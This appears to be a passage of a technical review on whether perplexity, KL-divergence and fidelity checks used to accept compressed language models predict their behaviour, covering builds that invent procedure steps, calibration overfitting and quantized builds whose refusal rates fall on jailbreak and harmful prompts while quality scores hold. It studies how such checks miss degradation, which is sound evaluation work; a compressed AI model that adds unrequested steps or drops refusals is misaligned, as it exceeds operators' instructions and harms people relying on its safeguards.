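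More importantly, the premise is often false. Developers of compression methods do optimise for perplexity or for closeness to the reference model's outputs. They calibrate on text, allocate bits by measured loss and publish the method that scores best. By the time a build reaches a gate that uses the same kind of measure, several people may already have worked to improve its score.

Still, the objection is right about many individual cases. A failed gate shows that the measure was a poor guide for that build, but not why. To establish Goodhart's law, an experimenter would need evidence that perplexity used to predict the behaviour and that optimisation pressure broke the link. If perplexity predicts lost refusals among builds made by plain rounding but not among calibrated ones, the causal variant is a good explanation. If it works for quantized builds but fails for low-rank ones, that points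 to a change of regime. If it never predicted refusals among builds anyone would consider deploying, it was an invalid measure. This distinction matters because an invalid measure needs replacing only once, but if a measure failed under pressure, developers can learn to optimise its replacement too.

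## Low-rank builds that pass every check and invent procedure steps

In July 2026, Kennedy and Kennedy compared the results of the gate described earlier with how compressed models follow written procedures. They claim in *Fidelity Is Not Safety* that a mildly truncated model can pass the perplexity, MMLU and fidelity checks and then add steps that aren't in its instructions. They also claim that magnitude pruning doesn't cause this at a similar perplexity. If they are right, models with the same perplexity ratio behave differently depending on the compression method, which is the change of regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

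### The test

Each prompt contains a synthetic standard operating procedure, like the instructions companies write for their technicians. It has ten steps, plus one that applies only under a stated condition. The prompt also contains a second procedure, the distractor, which the model should ignore. For example, a prompt might ask for the steps to restart a server and also include the steps for replacing a disk. The model answers by listing the steps it would follow.

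Kennedy and Kennedy used 24 procedures, each with three random seeds and two phrasings of the request, which makes 144 queries. The reference model and the build both answer every query. For each answer, the score *h* is the number of listed steps that don't belong to the target procedure, and the result is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{144}\sum_{i=1}^{144}\big(h_i^{\text{build}}-h_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

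Pairing the answers removes the effect of differences in difficulty, because a procedure that both models do equally badly on adds nothing to Δ. Kennedy and Kennedy pre-registered the test, fixing its design in advance, and chose a sample large enough to detect the effect they were looking for.

Recall, the share of correct steps that a model lists, would miss these additions.

### Results on three models

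On Mistral-7B, a low-rank build with a perplexity ratio of 1.069 listed 1.729 more invented steps per query than the reference model (249 more over 144 queries). A pruned build with a higher ratio, 1.176, showed no detectable increase in invented steps.

The truncated build had lost 0.067 nats per token and the pruned one 0.162, more than twice as much. A gate with a limit of 1.15 would therefore accept the truncated build, which invents steps, and reject the pruned one, which doesn't. Kennedy and Kennedy describe the pruning as matched to the same perplexity. The match is poor on Mistral, but this strengthens their argument, because the pruned build lost more and still followed the procedure.

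Different behaviours could produce this average. The build may add one or two steps to nearly every answer, or it may usually answer correctly but occasionally recite the whole distractor as well. About 23 recitations of an eleven-step procedure would produce the same total. An operator would probably notice a recitation of the wrong procedure but could easily miss a single plausible extra step.

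Kennedy and Kennedy report the same contrast between truncation and pruning on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, however, they found no build that passed the perplexity check and still invented steps. They explain that a failing build can pass the check only if the model has "headroom", meaning that it can be truncated somewhat before its perplexity exceeds the limit.

Separate measurements make this explanation plausible. *Complete-SVD* (Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of truncating Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3-8B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the procedure test. The table gives perplexity ratios calculated from the paper's results for builds with 10 percent fewer parameters in the compressed layers. C4 is a collection of web pages, and PTB, the Penn Treebank, is mostly newspaper text. IO-SVD is an earlier method designed to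 preserve the model's predicted probabilities, and Complete-SVD is the paper's own method.

| Model and method | WikiText-2 | C4 | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, IO-SVD | 1.15 | 1.58 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B, Complete-SVD | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, IO-SVD | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, Complete-SVD | 1.21 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3-8B, IO-SVD | 1.38 | 2.44 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3-8B, Complete-SVD | 1.43 | 2.36 | 2.32 |

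Removing a tenth of the parameters takes Llama far past the 1.15 limit on Wikipedia text, while Mistral and Qwen end up close to it. A perplexity gate would stop most truncated Llama builds, whether or not they invent procedure steps.

The table also shows how much the verdict depends on the test text. The Qwen build made with IO-SVD passes on WikiText-2 but fails badly on both other collections. Kalle and colleagues calibrated on WikiText-2, which the gate also uses. The effect of calibration is clearest in their comparison of two older methods on Mistral. ASVD scales the weights by the size of the activations before truncating, while SVD-LLM directly minimises the error in each layer's output on the calibration text. A developer who checked only WikiText-2 would see a large improvement from ASVD to SVD-LLM, because perplexity falls from 9.1 to 6.5. But it rises from 13.4 to 15.1 on C4 and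 from 49.1 to 66.1 on PTB.

Adding a C4 test to the gate would be easy and would catch many low-rank builds. It is unknown whether it would catch the Mistral build with a ratio of 1.069, because that build is milder than any in the table and nobody has reported how the number of invented steps varies with perplexity on C4.

#### Is pruning really harmless here?

Older work on summaries gives the pruning result some independent support. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed half the weights from five models, including Mistral 7B, and checked their summaries for claims that the source documents didn't support. They were surprised to find fewer such claims than in the original models' summaries. With unstructured pruning, the two more advanced methods they tried raised Mistral's perplexity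 on WikiText by 14 to 15 percent, about as much as the gate allows.

Their explanation is that pruned models rely more on the source document and reuse more of its words. Consistent with this, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that pruning harms a model's recall of facts stored in its weights before it harms the ability to use information in the prompt. Listing the steps of a procedure given in the prompt depends mainly on the second ability. Pruning may therefore do unusually little harm on this test, and a pruned build that lists steps correctly could still have lost knowledge an agent needs for other tasks.

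Copying more from the prompt also wouldn't protect a model from the distractor, because the distractor is in the prompt too. The model still has to choose the right procedure to copy from. Kennedy and Kennedy's pruned builds apparently kept that ability, which the summary experiments didn't test.

### One build with opposite results

In a paired test of output fidelity, a low-rank build of Qwen3-8B beat the build it was compared with, and the confidence interval excluded a tie. In the procedure test, the same weights produced more invented steps than the reference model, again with an interval that excluded zero. When two different builds are compared, some unnoticed difference between them could explain the result. Here both results come from one set of weights, so a good fidelity score and bad behaviour can occur together.

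A developer who truncates a model has to decide how many singular values to keep in each layer, and can keep more in layers where cuts do more harm. For this build, the fidelity probe was used to measure that harm and so set the allocation. The same probe was then used to certify the build, which affects how to interpret the result.

This looks like the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the probe helped decide where to cut and wasn't used only to choose among finished builds. Of the three causal effects that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, intervention on a shared cause fits best. The distribution of cuts across layers affects both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour, and the allocation puts the cuts where they change the reading least. In their example, the same students take two correlated tests. Teaching general test-taking skills may raise both scores, but one score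 then predicts the other less well. Metric manipulation is a worse fit, because the allocation changed the weights as well as the score.

However, one build can't establish that the allocation broke a relationship that used to hold. Kennedy and Kennedy instead call the probe a "fidelity oracle by construction", meaning that it correctly measures closeness to the reference model but could never detect this kind of failure. On that reading, the probe was never a valid test of safety.

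An experimenter could decide between the two explanations by truncating Qwen to several sizes, with equal cuts in every layer. If the causal explanation is right, the probe must predict invented steps among those builds. The scores of probe-allocated builds alone wouldn't be enough to decide. Gao and colleagues expected the causal and regressional variants to look alike in their data, because in both cases the proxy keeps improving while the goal does not.

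### Structured error multiplied by its size

Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the invented steps to the form of the compression error. Write *D* for the difference between the original weight matrix and its replacement. After truncation to *k* singular values,

$$D=W-\widehat W=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where each *σᵢ* is a discarded singular value and *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are its output and input directions. The layer no longer responds to any part of an input that lies along a discarded *vᵢ*, whereas magnitude pruning and rounding usually weaken many directions slightly and remove none of them completely.

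Suppose that one direction in a layer helps the model track which procedure a line belongs to, though nobody has located such a direction. The model can probably still tell the procedures apart if rounding weakens this signal by 2 percent. But if truncation removes it, the model has to rely on other cues, and lines from the distractor may start to look as relevant as lines from the target. Its general command of English needn't suffer, so perplexity might hardly change.

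Truncation removes the smallest singular values, but these can belong to directions that the model uses. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) removed one tenth of the singular values at a time and measured perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the up and down projections, the large matrices in a transformer's feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

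A probe based on random noise is particularly bad at detecting this loss. For a single linear layer, with many noise inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed, the formula for CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}}$$

Because CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, small ones barely affect it. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix where a quarter of the singular values are 0.2 and the rest are 1, truncating all 1,024 of the small ones leaves CKA at 0.9997. Adding random noise to the weights with the same total squared error would lower CKA to about 0.990, which is a drop from 1 about 37 times as large.

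These figures don't apply to a whole model, which has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, but they suggest how a low-rank build could win a fidelity comparison. An allocation guided by such a probe would tend to cut directions with small singular values, whether or not real prompts use them.

Structure alone can't fully explain the invented steps, because a tiny structured error should do no harm. Kennedy and Kennedy propose that the risk depends on coherence times rate, where coherence is roughly the share of the error that has a common structure and rate is the amount of error. They also built a two-number screen from these quantities. They write that the magnitude of the damage doesn't predict the failure, but this is true only of magnitude by itself, since rate is one of the two factors.

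Quantized builds also invented steps when the rounding was coarse enough. Rounding error is mostly unstructured, so an explanation based on structure alone would wrongly predict that quantization is safe at any strength. Multiplying coherence by rate accounts for the invented steps, because a low coherence and a large enough rate can give the same product as a high coherence and a small rate.

It also means the failure isn't unique to truncation. The paper calls the effect "operator-specific", but the compression methods seem to differ in how much error a model tolerates before it starts inventing steps, rather than dividing neatly into safe and dangerous ones. This is still a problem for a perplexity gate, which sets the same limit for every method.

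It is harder to say whether the two quantities multiply, because with three models and a limited number of builds, a sum or a pair of separate limits might fit equally well. A sharper test would compare two builds with the same product but different factors, such as a coherence of 0.8 with a rate of 0.1 and a coherence of 0.2 with a rate of 0.4. If the product determines how many steps a build invents, the two should invent about the same number. Restoring a few discarded directions and checking whether the extra steps disappear would test the causal part of the explanation more directly.

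### How much of the claim holds

In Kennedy and Kennedy's results, only Mistral clearly passes the perplexity check and fails the behaviour test. The Qwen build they mark as passing has a perplexity ratio of 1.17, above the limit of 1.15, and Llama shows no evasion. The results therefore don't fully support their broadest claim, that mildly compressed models from three families pass every check and then invent steps.

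The Qwen build fails the perplexity check because it is just over the limit of 1.15. That limit is a convention, and a tester with a slightly looser one would have accepted the build, but one can't relax a threshold after seeing the result and still call it a pass. The comparison between fidelity and behaviour on Qwen doesn't depend on the perplexity limit.

The MMLU check is even weaker evidence, because the paper tabulates no MMLU scores. Evidence from other work is mixed on whether truncated builds would pass. *LowRankArena* (2026) compared low-rank methods with structured pruning on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the low-rank builds stayed competitive on multiple-choice questions even where their perplexity on C4 was much worse. Builds made with two of the methods scored above chance on all seven tasks despite C4 perplexities of 80.94 and 54.36, which mean that they predicted ordinary web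 text very badly.

On the other hand, the IO-SVD builds that Kalle and colleagues made with 10 percent fewer parameters lost 4 to 7 percentage points of average accuracy on common benchmarks. A drop of that size on MMLU would be at or beyond the edge of the confidence interval for 513 questions. The Mistral build in the procedure test was compressed less and may well have lost less accuracy. Without the scores, though, readers can't verify Kennedy and Kennedy's claim that it passed every check.

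#### What counts as an invented step

The score counts any listed step that isn't in the target procedure. A model that copies "disconnect the disk" from the distractor is therefore penalised in the same way as one that makes up "delete the old log files" when neither procedure mentions log files. Kennedy and Kennedy describe the invented steps as never having been in the instructions, but this score can't show that.

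Steps copied from the distractor and steps the model made up can both be dangerous when an agent is in use. Companies often put several documents into an agent's prompt, so confusion between procedures is a realistic failure. A developer could prevent much of the copying by giving the agent only one procedure at a time, but this wouldn't stop the model from making up steps. Counting the two kinds of step separately would need no new model runs, only a comparison of each extra step with the distractor's text.

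The models also list steps without carrying them out. A system that executed the list might reject an impossible step or ask a person to approve it. It might also carry out the extra step and base later decisions on the result. The score counts a redundant check of a status light the same as an unrequested shutdown, so the figure of 1.729 extra steps measures how often a build departs from its instructions but is little guide to how much harm follows.

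The number of independent observations is probably also smaller than 144. Each procedure appears six times, and a confusing procedure is likely to cause trouble in several of its six runs. If the correlation between runs of the same procedure is 0.5, the 144 queries carry about as much information as 41 independent ones, and confidence intervals that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of nearly two. An effect as large as Mistral's could easily remain detectable after correcting for this. The test found no detectable increase for the pruned builds, but with such a small effective sample it could have missed a modest problem.

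#### Evidence from other groups

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. The paper is a preprint, and its behaviour test covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may separate two procedures more reliably. They may also tolerate more truncation before their perplexity rises, which would make it easier for a bad build to pass.

*Decomposed Trust* examined several low-rank methods on models of different sizes and found that some aspects of safety got worse while others improved. Compressed models protected personal information less well during conversations and became less fair, but they were generally more robust to adversarial prompts. Their ethical judgments got worse when the prompt contained no examples, and adding examples partly reversed the decline. A single safety score would have averaged these changes together, and a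 single fidelity score doesn't show whether any of them was an improvement or a decline.

A year before Kennedy and Kennedy, *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argued that compression research focused too narrowly on perplexity and language-understanding tasks. It introduced a benchmark that covers workflows, tool use, long prompts and practical applications. The benchmark tests whether compressed agents can do the work, which doesn't show whether they also add steps.

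The closest independent support for the claim about low-rank builds comes from the Qwen results of Kalle and colleagues. With 10 percent fewer parameters, IO-SVD gives a WikiText-2 ratio of 1.13 and an average benchmark accuracy of 57.9 percent, while Complete-SVD gives 1.21 and 56.7 percent. A gate with a limit of 1.15 would accept only the IO-SVD build, which also has the higher accuracy. But the Complete-SVD build did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. IFEval doesn't measure invented steps, and neither build's behaviour with operating procedures is known. Still, a separate group using a different task also found that the low-rank build with the better scores on the usual checks followed instructions less well.

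## Choosing among near-identical quantized models by KL divergence

Most people who run a compressed model download a quantized build that somebody else has published, and a popular model may have dozens of builds of similar size. A perplexity limit is little help in choosing among them, because most plausible candidates pass. Many users therefore prefer the build with the lowest KL divergence, and some researchers encourage this. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026), which proposes a new quantization method, calls KL divergence "a reliable proxy for evaluating overall model degradation".

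In June 2026, Nikolić and colleagues tested whether builds with lower KL divergence give better answers. They took 28 published builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised for code. They measured each build's KL divergence on WikiText and averaged its scores on benchmarks of coding, tool calling, instruction following, mathematics and general knowledge. The Qwen average leaves out MMLU because even the reference model ignored the required answer format.

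### A correlation that disappears near the reference

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between KL divergence and average score. The correlation is −1 if the build with the lower KL always has the higher score, and 0 if the two rankings have no consistent relationship.

| Builds compared | Qwen builds | Correlation (95% interval) | Devstral builds | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
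| All | 28 | −0.72 (−0.89 to −0.39) | 41 | −0.86 (−0.95 to −0.68) |
| Low KL | 17 | 0.00 (−0.53 to 0.54) | 16 | −0.24 (−0.63 to 0.33) |
| High KL | 11 | −0.80 (−1.00 to −0.29) | 25 | −0.94 (−0.99 to −0.81) |
| At least 99% of the reference's score | 18 | −0.07 (−0.55 to 0.47) | 22 | −0.23 (−0.63 to 0.29) |

Among the low-KL builds, which are the ones a careful user would compare, KL divergence has no detectable relationship with quality. The two are correlated across all builds, but mostly because of the heavily compressed ones. The smallest Devstral build, at 1.88 bits per weight, scores 0.089, while the mildly compressed ones score about 0.70, so a user can choose between them without measuring KL.

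Nikolić and colleagues repeated the calculation with 14 versions of the metric (13 for Devstral). They tried the median and the worst 1 percent of tokens instead of the mean, and perplexity and top-1 agreement instead of KL. They also used longer contexts, and conversational text in which only the response counted. No version gave a correlation stronger than 0.25 near the reference. All the versions use the same builds and scores, so they aren't independent confirmations. Three of them (the perplexity ratio, the perplexity difference and the difference in log perplexity) must rank the builds identically, because the reference model's perplexity is constant.

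They also measured KL on individual coding problems. For five Qwen builds, the typical KL on problems the build failed was only 8 to 22 percent higher than on problems it solved. They then compared each of five low-KL builds with one slightly more compressed build, on the problems that exactly one of the two had solved. The build with the lower KL on a given problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

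### Volume and direction

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped, meaning that compression changed them from right to wrong or the reverse. On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the number of flips was 0.981.

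Nikolić and colleagues count the two kinds of flip separately. Suppose a benchmark has *N* problems. Let ℓ be the number that the build solves and the reference model doesn't, and *d* the number that the reference model solves and the build doesn't. All other problems contribute equally to both scores, so

$$\text{score}_{\text{build}}=\text{score}_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\ell-d}{N}$$

Now define the volume of disagreement as vol = ℓ + *d*, and the direction *f* = ℓ/vol as the share of flips that are improvements. Then ℓ = *f* · vol and *d* = (1 − *f*) · vol. Subtracting gives ℓ − *d* = vol · (2*f* − 1), and therefore

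$$\text{score}_{\text{build}}=\text{score}_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\text{vol}\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

If exactly half the flips are improvements, *f* is 0.5 and the score stays the same however many answers change. *Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that quantizing Teuken-7B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy on 1,838 questions about physical common sense only from 68.9 to 68.7 percent, but flipped 4.84 percent of its answers. That is 89 flips, roughly 43 improvements and 46 losses.

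The formula also shows that a build that changes more answers can be the better one. Suppose the reference model solves 350 of 500 coding problems, or 70 percent. Build A flips 20 answers, gaining 5 problems and losing 15, and scores 68 percent. Build B flips 60 answers, gaining 33 problems and losing 27, and scores 71.2 percent. Build A stays closer to the reference model and will probably have the lower KL divergence, but build B solves more problems.

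This is arithmetic and would be true whatever KL measured, so the evidence is in how KL relates to volume (how many answers change) and direction (whether they change for better or worse). Among the low-KL Qwen builds, KL's rank correlation is 0.94 with volume and −0.14 with direction. For Devstral, the separation is less clear, at 0.55 and −0.41. Over all builds, the correlation with direction is strongly negative for both models. Heavy compression therefore changes many answers and mostly makes them worse, while mild compression changes fewer answers, and KL gives little indication of whether those answers improve.

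#### Why mild damage leaves the score almost unchanged

Many flips are improvements, even though three of the four options on each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. A 4-bit version changed 6.1 percent of the original model's right answers and 14.4 percent of its wrong ones.

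Suppose a model starts with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and compression changes them at these rates. The model loses about 31 right answers. It also changes 72 wrong ones, and if a third of those become right, it gains 24. The score falls by only 0.7 percentage points, even though 55 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Heavier compression disturbs the model enough to overcome the larger margins too, so they no longer protect the right answers.

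A large amount of change from the original model can be harmful even when the benchmark score holds. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended, two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. Those models had to write whole replies, so a changed token could affect everything after it. The amount of change also matters to a company that has tested a model carefully and wants the compressed version to behave the same way.

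*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) also supports the distinction. It measured how often compression changes a model's top-ranked token and found that, for a given model and text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If this applies to the low-KL Qwen builds, the build with the highest KL (0.058) changes about 2.7 times as many tokens as the build with the lowest (0.008), although its KL is about seven times as high.

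Felicio also compared two pruned versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B on grade-school mathematics. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same share of changed tokens. The version made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the one made with Wanda, which uses sample text to decide which weights matter, gained 4.8 points. Models with equal divergence can therefore differ widely in accuracy, although both of these are further from their reference model than the low-KL builds above.

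### How firm the finding is

The most obvious weakness is that Nikolić and colleagues chose a KL cutoff below which the correlation with quality wasn't statistically significant, and then reported that lack of significance as a result. With few enough builds, one can nearly always find such a cutoff. For 17 builds, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 in absolute value to be significant at their 0.10 level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

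They knew this and also tried a definition that doesn't use KL (the last row of the table). A build counts as near the reference if it keeps at least 99 percent of the reference model's average score. The correlation is again close to zero for Qwen and weak for Devstral, and it stays insignificant if the requirement is relaxed to 98.5 percent. This definition removes the circularity, but discarding every build with a low score also discards the builds that KL would have been right to reject, and that weakens a correlation too.

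In fact, some loss of correlation is unavoidable whenever the range of KL values shrinks, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, and the spread of KL shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original size, a correlation ρ becomes

$$\rho'=\frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

With ρ = 0.72 and *u* = 0.2, the result is about 0.20. A drop from −0.72 to −0.20 would therefore need no special explanation. The confidence intervals near the reference are also too wide to distinguish −0.20 from zero.

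The formula is meant for linear correlations, but 0.72 is a rank correlation. The linear correlation, calculated from the paper's list of builds, is −0.92 across all 28 Qwen builds. The spread of KL near the reference is 24 percent of the full spread, so the formula predicts a correlation of about −0.49 there. The actual correlation among the 17 builds near the reference is −0.04. KL thus seems to lose more of its ranking power near the reference than the narrower range explains, though with so few builds the gap could be chance.

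The near-zero correlation among the 17 low-KL Qwen builds also depends on two builds from ByteShape, a publisher of quantized models with which all four authors are affiliated. ByteShape made 10 of the 28 Qwen builds and 8 of the 41 Devstral builds. Its two builds in the low-KL Qwen group have the highest KL values in that group, and one has the best score of all 28. Without them, the rank correlation changes from 0.00 to about −0.28 and the linear correlation from −0.04 to about −0.41, which is almost exactly what would be expected for the remaining 15 given the narrower range. ByteShape benefits if customers stop treating a higher KL as a defect. However, the paper lists the score of every build, and none of the low-KL Devstral builds is ByteShape's.

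#### Are the differences real?

KL can't rank builds by quality if their quality is practically the same. Two of the low-KL Devstral builds are 6-bit versions from different publishers, both with 6.56 bits per weight and a KL of 0.0027. One scores 0.711 and the other 0.697. All 16 builds in the group score between 0.690 and 0.711, so two files that should be nearly interchangeable differ by two-thirds of the range. Much of the variation that KL didn't predict is probably noise in the benchmark scores.

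Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about KL. Across seven models, they found that accuracy falls roughly linearly as KL rises, even close to the reference. They use this relationship to choose how many bits a build needs. They also found that an uncompressed model's results vary by about 1 percent from run to run when it samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, as most deployed models do.

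The two results are compatible if the trend is real but shallow, so that it is visible across many builds but mostly hidden by noise when a user compares only two. Differences between publishers may also contribute, because Helcig and colleagues designed one method and varied its precision, whereas the Qwen builds come from five publishers with different recipes. Either way, a large difference in KL is a good reason to reject a build, but a small one is of very little use for predicting which build will do the task better.

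### Calibrating on text like the test text

A developer can also lower KL and perplexity without improving the build for its intended use. GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, calibrates layer by layer. If *W* is a layer's weight matrix, *Ŵ* its rounded version and the columns of *X* the layer's inputs on the calibration text, the method tries to minimise

$$\|WX-\widehat WX\|^2$$

Some rounding error is inevitable, so the method puts it where it has little effect on the calibration text. For example, a layer might receive one pattern of input mainly from encyclopedia prose and another mainly from tool calls. One rounding gives a squared error of 1 on the prose pattern and 9 on the tool-call pattern, and another gives 3 on both. If prose accounts for 95 percent of the calibration input, the average errors are 1.4 and 3, and the method picks the first rounding. On an agent's transcripts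 that contain both patterns equally, the first rounding has an average error of 5 and the second still has 3, but a test on Wikipedia articles would favour the first.

Unsloth, which publishes quantized builds, says in its documentation that calibrating on Wikipedia-related text makes builds overfit and lowers their perplexity on Wikipedia test sets. It adds that most builds calibrated in the usual way "naturally perform better on KL Divergence benchmarks that also use Wikipedia data". Unsloth competes with the publishers of those builds, so it is not a neutral source. But its claim is consistent with how calibration works, and Unsloth reports running its own comparisons on the standard Wikipedia sets, where its chat-oriented calibration would be at a disadvantage.

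The practice continues in research. *REAL-Q* (2026) calibrates its method on about 4 million tokens of WikiText-2 and uses KL divergence on the test portion of the same collection as its main measure of fidelity. The paper's defence is that the test articles were held out, so the improvement reflects generalisation to unseen text. Holding them out rules out fitting to particular passages, but the method could still be fitting to encyclopedia prose in general, since the test articles are written in it too.

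#### Better perplexity, worse arithmetic

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much this matters for a practical task, answering financial questions. The researchers compressed Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, using WikiText wherever a method needed calibration text. The table shows three 4-bit builds. Plain rounding uses no calibration text, and AWQ uses it only to rescale the weights before rounding. The last two columns give average scores, the first on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence and the second on questions that mostly require calculations from financial reports.

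| Build | WikiText perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| Plain rounding | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 |

All three builds would pass a perplexity limit of 1.15. GPTQ has a better perplexity than AWQ but scores 3.8 points lower on numerical questions. Perplexity ranks all six compression methods in the study correctly by their losses on classification, but not by their losses on calculations.

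GPTQ removes more than three-fifths of the extra loss per token that plain rounding causes on WikiText, yet it does no better than plain rounding on numerical questions. We would expect this under the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because calibration improves the score in a way that does little for the goal. However, the two methods differ in more than their use of calibration text, so this comparison alone can't prove that the choice of text is responsible.

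Ye and colleagues therefore kept the quantization method fixed and changed the calibration text. When they calibrated with a mixture of financial tasks of the same total length, the GPTQ model regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on numerical questions. On two of the question sets, the new text corrected 62 percent of the errors that compression had introduced, but only 15 percent of those that the reference model had also made. The AWQ model, however, lost a further point with the financial text.

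The mixture came from the training portions of the same ten benchmarks that Ye and colleagues used for testing, and had the same format. This is sensible for a bank that wants those tasks done well. But anyone who adopted the ten benchmarks as an acceptance test would again be testing on the kind of text used for calibration, and could no longer assume that a good score carries over to other tasks.

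### From task quality to safety

All the outcomes in this section measure task quality. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or goes beyond its instructions. A tool-calling benchmark comes closest to testing agent behaviour, but it scores whether the model makes the right call for the task, and a model can make the right call while carrying out a harmful task. The results can't show that low-KL builds are unsafe, but they remove one reason to think that the build with the lowest KL is the safest, because a lower KL doesn't reliably indicate a better build even on the ordinary tasks people use these models for.

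The formula for volume and direction also applies to refusals, if a refusal counts as a solved problem, but the balance of flips could be quite different. Suppose a reference model refuses 475 of 500 harmful requests, and compression changes 8 percent of its decisions to refuse and 8 percent of its decisions to comply. The compressed model loses 38 refusals and gains 2, so the refusal rate falls from 95 to 87.8 percent. The same number of flips might have cancelled out on a coding benchmark where the model started with about half the answers right. Fewer refusals will change if the model refuses with large margins, but only a test on harmful requests can establish that.

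Volume does limit how far the refusal rate can fall. Since *f* can't be lower than 0, the drop can't exceed vol/*N*. If a build changes 1 percent of its decisions on a set of harmful requests, its refusal rate on that set can fall by at most one percentage point. The tester has to count those changes on the harmful requests, because KL divergence on Wikipedia articles doesn't limit the drop.

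## Refusals lost while output quality holds

In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), Zhichao Xu and colleagues examined whether compression changes a model's behaviour in ways that the usual scores miss. They tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 7B and two Tülu 2 models for toxic text, stereotypes and false answers, and argued that perplexity is a poor proxy for the safety of a compressed model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main finding of *Beyond Perplexity* as unpredictable representational harm under extreme quantization. This harm, the portrayal of groups of people in stereotyped or demeaning ways, fell disproportionately on protected groups.

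*Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, reported a less alarming result about the trustworthiness of compressed models. As *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes, moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved trustworthiness or even improved it compared with coarser compression. A developer therefore couldn't tell from this early work whether a particular build would be more or less safe than its reference model.

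In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip the safety test at an acceptance gate if a build's answers are as good as before.

### The audit of 51 builds

The audit covers six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. Each comes in six or seven llama.cpp formats, whose names show roughly how many bits they use per weight (Q8_0, Q6_K and so on down to Q2_K). All except phi-2, whose architecture the AWQ software couldn't handle, also come in both 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Of the 51 combinations of model and format, six serve as baselines, at 16 bits for the smaller models and 8 bits for the two 7B models.

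Three scores measure quality on ordinary tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. BERTScore uses another language model to compare the meanings of the words in an answer and a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, and the coherence score compares the meanings of whole sentences. All three rate text that the build generated, so they avoid one weakness of perplexity.

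The safety tests use 468 other prompts. They include 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 120 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. The refusal rate is calculated from these 220 prompts. The rest test truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality holds while its refusals fall:

$$\Delta Q\ge -2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta R\le -10$$

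Here Δ*Q* is the change in BERTScore and Δ*R* the change in refusal rate, both in percentage points from the baseline. A "near-hidden-danger" build may lose up to 5 points of quality. The table lists the nine hidden-danger builds and the one near-hidden-danger build, Mistral in the Q2_K format.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
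| llama3.2-1b | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| llama3.2-1b | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| llama3.2-3b | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| llama3.2-3b | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| mistral-7b | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| mistral-7b | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| mistral-7b | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| qwen2.5-7b | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

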